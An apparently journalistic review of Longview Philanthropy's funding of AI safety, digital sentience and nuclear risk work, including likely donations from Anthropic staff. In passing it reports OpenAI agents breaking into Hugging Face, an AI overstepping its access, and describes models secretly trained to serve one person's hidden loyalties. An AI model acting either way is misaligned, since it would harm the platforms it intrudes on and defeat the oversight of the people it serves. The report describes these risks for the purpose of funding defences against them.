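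The case for advising is that many rich people would otherwise give little. David Callahan of Inside Philanthropy told Transformer that the very rich tend towards "modest giving or inaction", especially early on, partly because they are busy. Kat Rosqueta, who directs a philanthropy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, said that people who have worked hard in one part of the tech industry have had little time to understand the problems their money could address. Suppose an adviser's picks do only half as much good as the best available grants, but having an adviser triples the chance that a client gives at all, from 20% to 60%. The expected good still rises by half (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, against 0.2). Habryka himself accepts a version of this argument. When Chen wondered why donors were choosing Longview, Habryka asked what else they were going to do.

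When GWWC asked 16 fundraising organisations which evaluators they might start relying on after a favourable review, Longview got six mentions, more than any other evaluator but one. In *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026), the founders of a public database of AI safety projects write that Longview and other established funders are especially well suited to larger grants, repeat recipients and projects already in their networks. They expect smaller and newer projects to fall outside that range, so a donor who wants to give $30,000 to an unknown researcher will probably do better elsewhere.

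### Money from Anthropic

This dispute matters more because Longview's donors are about to become much richer. Chen told Habryka that Anthropic employees with money to give seemed to be planning to give it "mostly to Longview". This is hearsay, and Chen named no donors or sums. He may have meant giving through Longview's funds, on its advice, or both. But the claim is plausible. In late February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, and in March Transformer named Longview as one of several advisers likely to benefit from their giving. Longview has given money to Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, as the article disclosed in an update.

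Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes. Transformer put those promises at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. If the founders still own the same share, the promises are now worth about $150 billion on paper. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026 probably came to less than $5 billion. Much of the founders' money may go to other causes. But if Longview advised on 1% of what they promised, that would be $1.5 billion, more than Coefficient Giving expects to direct to AI from Good Ventures in all of 2026.

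Longview would have competition for these clients, including from its main backer, Coefficient Giving, which says it now advises dozens of other AI safety funders.

Donations from Anthropic's staff would also diversify the field's funding less than Longview's 2025 argument might suggest. The staff could fund projects that Coefficient Giving has turned down, but their wealth depends on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that the same is true of older funders such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose most of their value, say 80%, within two years, which would hit old and new donors together. One commenter on a draft relayed a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher.

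The more serious problem is that people who own shares in AI companies would be paying for the groups that check on those companies. Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Yet Transformer reported that Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. Even if no donor asks for a favourable verdict, donors may prefer groups that help companies act responsibly to groups such as PauseAI, which is unlikely to get much of the money, according to Transformer.

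Longview could reduce the problem by choosing the recipients of a pooled fund itself, since they would then have less reason to please any one donor. But pooling makes it harder for recipients to tell whose money they are taking. Tarbell, for example, refuses personal donations from employees of leading AI companies. If such an employee paid into the FAIF and the fund then made a grant to Tarbell, the employee's money would reach Tarbell despite that rule unless Longview kept it separate. The due diligence described on Longview's website covers recipients but not the source of donors' wealth, so groups with rules like Tarbell's or METR's would have to ask Longview where the money came from.

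## What the AI and nuclear programmes have funded

Longview Philanthropy says it directed more than $50 million to over 50 projects in 2025. It has also put the total above $60 million, more than twice the 2024 figure. According to its mid-2025 job notice, *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)*, "directed" covers both payments from funds Longview holds and gifts that donors made themselves on its advice. Some of those donors might have supported the same projects anyway.

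Longview expected to direct "tens of millions of dollars" to AI work that year. It doesn't appear to have published a more exact figure for AI, or any total for 2026. In June 2026 it was "rapidly scaling" its grantmaking, according to another of its job notices, *US AI Policy Grantmaker*.

The longest public list of recipients comes from the US charity's tax filings, reproduced in Kindora, a database of American grantmakers. It shows 15 grants worth $6.19 million in the latest year. Kindora lists them under 2026, but it also lists five earlier grants under 2025 that Impala dates to 2024, so the 15 grants are probably from 2025. If so, they make up about an eighth of the $50 million. The British company or the donors themselves presumably paid most of the rest.

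Nuclear and biosecurity projects received about a tenth of the money on the list, and nearly all the rest went to organisations that work at least partly on AI. The three largest grants were $1.6 million to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, $1.3 million to RAND and $1.05 million to MATS. Michael Aird's ties to RAND and MATS would matter for any renewal, but Longview probably decided on these grants before he took over the AI programme around the start of 2026.

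### What the AI programme pays for

US policy is one of the programme's main priorities. The clearest example on the tax list is Horizon, which places people with technical expertise in government. Longview's policy staff follow the oversight and testing of advanced systems, export controls on chips, and state laws. They also look for founders and encourage existing organisations to start new teams, so some of the grants go to founders and teams who wouldn't otherwise have applied.

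Longview planned to spend $2 million to $10 million on compute verification through a 2025 call for proposals, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*. These mechanisms are devices or software on AI chips that can check or limit how people use the chips. One use is to detect chips smuggled into countries in breach of export controls. Servers at known locations send the chip a message and time its reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip over fibre takes five milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make it seem closer without copying its secret key to another machine.

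Longview wanted a prototype that could locate a chip to within 100 to 500 kilometres, which is enough to tell the United States from China but not always Singapore from Malaysia. It also wanted chips that slow down unless they hold a valid digital licence. The issuer could refuse to renew the licence if the chip was in the wrong place.

The chips' owners could try to tamper with the devices, and Longview Philanthropy accepts that a rival state willing to cheat openly would probably succeed. The devices, which could work alongside inspections and cameras, are meant to deter a country or company that would cheat only if it expected to get away with it. Their value for an international agreement therefore depends on how much the countries involved fear being caught.

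The same call covered AI security. A trained model is a set of files, often hundreds of gigabytes, that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Longview offered to pay for devices that limit how fast data can leave the machines holding the model. At 100 kilobytes a second, for example, copying 500 gigabytes would take about 58 days, which would give the developer time to notice. Longview also wanted sealed enclosures for chips, and it wanted outside teams to try to break every device.

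There is no equally clear public example of Longview funding work on the governance of AI by middle powers. The closest are the grants it made through its Emerging Challenges Fund for work on European AI rules.

Some of the larger grants support research and training. MATS received $1.05 million to expand its programme for early-career AI safety researchers, and Neuromatch received $310,000 for similar training. METR received $173,000 in general support.

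In 2026 Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* offered grants, typically of $100,000 to $2 million a year, for work to stop a small group from using AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. The subject was new for Longview, and none of its officers' job descriptions mentions it. Longview argues that anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers, officials and judges to cooperate, and some of them refuse. If AI systems do most of those jobs, fewer people can refuse. Someone could also train a widely used model to secretly serve them. Longview thinks steps that would be hard to reverse could plausibly happen within five years.

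The twelve priority areas include detecting such hidden loyalties, making AI agents obey the law, and legislative oversight of AI in the security services. Applications closed on 2 July. Longview warned applicants that tools for checking how companies train their models could also help a government control the training. Some of the chip devices it offered to fund in 2025 carry the same risk, and in that call it strongly favoured designs that reveal as little as possible about what a chip is doing.

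### The Frontier AI Fund

Between December 2024 and September 2025 the FAIF raised $20 million and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. The grants funded research, engineering, training, communications and advocacy. The fund had raised only about $9 million by the middle of 2025, so more than half of the $20 million arrived after that.

The average is about $617,000 per organisation, but it may not describe a typical grant. If one organisation received $5 million, the other 17 received an average of about $359,000. Longview has since removed both dollar figures from the fund's page but kept the number of recipients.

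Longview sends the fund's reports only to its donors, though it will share the first one with people considering a gift of more than $100,000. It argues that privacy lets it support riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects. Outsiders can't see how much went to advocacy, how large the biggest grant was, or what Longview expected each grant to achieve. Some recipients are probably on the list of grants in the US charity's tax return, but the list doesn't show which fund paid for which grant.

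### Digital minds and the dispute over them

Longview started its private Digital Sentience Fund in 2025. It also formed a consortium with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures to support research fellowships, career changes and applied projects in digital sentience. The tax list includes a related grant of $240,000 to the University of Pennsylvania for a fellowship on using neuroscience methods to assess AI systems.

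Zach Freitas-Groff, who manages the fund, gave his reasons in Longview Philanthropy's *Digital sentience funding opportunities*. He wrote that only a few dozen people worked on these questions full time, that society may soon create large numbers of systems whose nature nobody understands, and that early decisions about how to treat them may be hard to undo. He acknowledged that he is an economist with no background in philosophy or computer science, and said he would try various approaches and see which worked.

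In November 2025 a commenter on Longview Philanthropy's EA Forum fundraising post endorsed the FAIF but not the Digital Sentience Fund. The commenter held this view weakly and hadn't looked closely at the Digital Sentience Fund, but expected it to pay for assorted research and unfocused field-building (bringing new people and organisations into a subject). They wanted a funder to start from one of two goals, preventing an AI takeover or making the long-term future go well if none happens, and work backwards to what would help.

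Freitas-Groff replied that the second of these was already his goal, though the fund's work has to concern the wellbeing of AI systems fairly directly. He said the projects the critic favoured would be near the top of his own list, but he also thought broader research and field-building were among the best ways to reach the goal.

The critic was somewhat reassured but still thought broad field-building had roughly no value. The critic argued that most recruits would study whether today's systems are conscious or how to improve those systems' welfare in the short term. Few would ask which minds humanity should eventually spread through space, and Longview probably couldn't steer them towards that question later. The critic also acknowledged that there might be no great grants available in the area.

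Someone else replied that a political decision will mostly determine which minds people create in large numbers. On this view, the best preparation is a community with a reputation for good research, relationships with the people who will matter, and early norms for how humans and AI systems treat each other, and work on today's systems helps build all of these. The critic wasn't sure what anyone should do now, but thought people would make more progress by starting from the distant future.

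The disagreement is largely about what recruits do later, which Longview could check by following its fellows' careers. The field is so small that it would matter even if only a small share of recruits moved on to long-term questions. If the fund brought in 50 people and one in ten made that move, five more people would be working on those questions. The critic's case is strongest if those five would have come anyway, or if the other 45 set the field's agenda.

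Longview still supports field-building. Its 2026 call again offered fellowships for people moving into the subject, according to its *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*. But Freitas-Groff had become more interested in how society should respond to AI systems that have moral status, or that people believe have it. He also wanted more research on what it would mean for an AI system to experience something as good or bad, a question he thought others had neglected in favour of consciousness.

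### The Emerging Challenges Fund

Longview launched the ECF in August 2022. Grants had to meet Longview's usual criteria. Longview also preferred projects that a range of donors could understand the case for, and that would benefit from having many backers rather than one.

Longview Philanthropy published these grants for 2023 and 2024. "Joint" means that another Longview fund or a partner also contributed to the project.

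| Year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | METR | $220,000 (joint) | Automated tests of AI systems |
| 2023 | Harvard University | $110,000 (joint) | Research on language models' beliefs and safeguards |
| 2023 | FAR.AI | $100,000 | Finding weaknesses in superhuman AI |
| 2023 | Nuclear Threat Initiative | $100,000 | Work on the Biological Weapons Convention |
| 2023 | Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics | $80,000 | Research on catastrophic biological risks |
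| 2023 | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | $52,000 (joint) | Research on nuclear escalation |
| 2023 | Blueprint Biosecurity | $50,000 (joint) | Plan for ultraviolet light that disinfects air |
| 2023 | Brown University and Oregon Research Institute | $20,000 (joint) | Reducing bias in nuclear decisions |
| 2024 | Six EU civil society organisations | $733,000 | Emergency support for work on the EU AI Act |
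| 2024 | Council on Strategic Risks | $210,000 | Promoting non-nuclear deterrence |
| 2024 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | $150,000 | Placing technical experts in government |
| 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $150,000 | Advice on biosecurity and AI policy |
| 2024 | Pacific Forum | $50,000 (joint) | Unofficial talks between the US and China |

The European grants made up 57% of the 2024 total. The European Union had invited the six groups to help draft the AI Act's Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the law. Longview argued that the case for funding them was easy to follow, that they needed funding from varied sources to stay credibly independent, and that the fund could pay quickly.

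Longview didn't name the six in its summary, but some of them probably appear in the tax filings. In 2024 the US charity paid $219,000 to Rethink Priorities, $51,000 to Players Philanthropy Fund and $18,843 to the AI Objectives Institute, all for work on AI governance in Europe.

In 2025 the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, or about $690 each (Longview Philanthropy, 2025, *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF*). It made six grants that year. Longview's summary covers AI governance in the United States and Europe, training people for government, and discussions between the US and China about AI and arms control. The research grants covered what AI systems can do, whether they could help someone make a biological weapon, and how rapid progress might affect society. All of these subjects involve AI, so the grants were much less varied than in 2023, when five of the eight went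 to biological or nuclear risks.

Longview was still asking for donations in November 2025, but it closed the fund in 2026. Longview says in its closing notice that the fund granted more than $3.5 million in total. It closed the fund because running a public fund across several causes takes sustained attention, and Longview is better placed to advise major donors. In 2025, 2,171 people gave $1.5 million, about as much as one or two of Longview's core clients might give in a year, so the decision makes sense as a use of staff time.

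The final round was to include gifts that reached Giving What We Can by 30 September. Longview promised a final report later in 2026 but doesn't appear to have published it by early December. It pointed donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which covers the same risks. But Longview hadn't evaluated that fund in depth, and some of the fund's money had gone to the ECF. The ECF's closure ends the only regular public account of Longview's AI grants.

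### Nuclear weapons

Longview entered the nuclear field as the MacArthur Foundation, the field's largest private funder, was leaving. MacArthur had supplied about half of all philanthropic money for nuclear security, or roughly $28 million to $36 million a year according to the two estimates Longview cited in 2022. Longview reasoned that many good people would soon need support. Its first grant was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, mainly to develop and promote policies that make a conflict less likely to turn nuclear.

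The nuclear programme focuses on wars involving the United States, Russia and China because Longview considers these the most extreme risks. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor under negotiation. China is adding about 100 warheads a year. According to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, around 2,100 of the world's 12,200 nuclear weapons are on high alert, so a leader could have them launched within minutes. Philanthropists spend about $45 million a year on reducing nuclear risk worldwide, and less than half of that goes to the work Longview considers most relevant.

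The nuclear programme has made more than 50 grants. Its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund pays for research that officials could use when a political opportunity arises, and training for people who might later work in government. It also supports talks between experts from rival countries, sometimes with officials taking part, which can continue when formal diplomacy stops. The grants listed in the US charity's tax filing include $338,000 for a nuclear policy working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and $93,500 for a student fellowship at the University of Chicago.

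In 2025 Longview helped launch the $10 million Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. The other members are Carnegie Corporation of New York, PAX sapiens, Founders Pledge and the Global Challenges Foundation. Nearly 500 applicants responded to its first call for proposals, and 12 received a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The members considered $68 million worth of proposals promising, so money seems to have been a bigger constraint than ideas.

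Longview helped pay for ten of the 12 projects, worth $4.55 million in all, but Carnegie Corporation of New York doesn't give each member's share. The largest grant among the ten, $680,000, went to the Atlantic Council to develop ways of managing a nuclear crisis. Three of the projects concern weapons or escalation in space, including a $600,000 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of how inspectors could verify compliance with the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Another project received $473,500 to estimate China's nuclear programme from open sources. A second call closed in May 2026.

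Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* lists the effect of AI on nuclear stability as one of the fund's priorities, but none of the 12 project titles mentions AI. The closest is a $385,000 project at the University of Pennsylvania on US-China competition and emerging technologies.

The clearest AI grant is an older one to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. It supports a study of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the forces. In the institute's announcement, *IST Launching New Initiative with Support from Longview Philanthropy* (2024), Matthew Gentzel said research and wargames would help identify which uses of AI could weaken or strengthen control over the weapons. The institute didn't disclose the grant's size.
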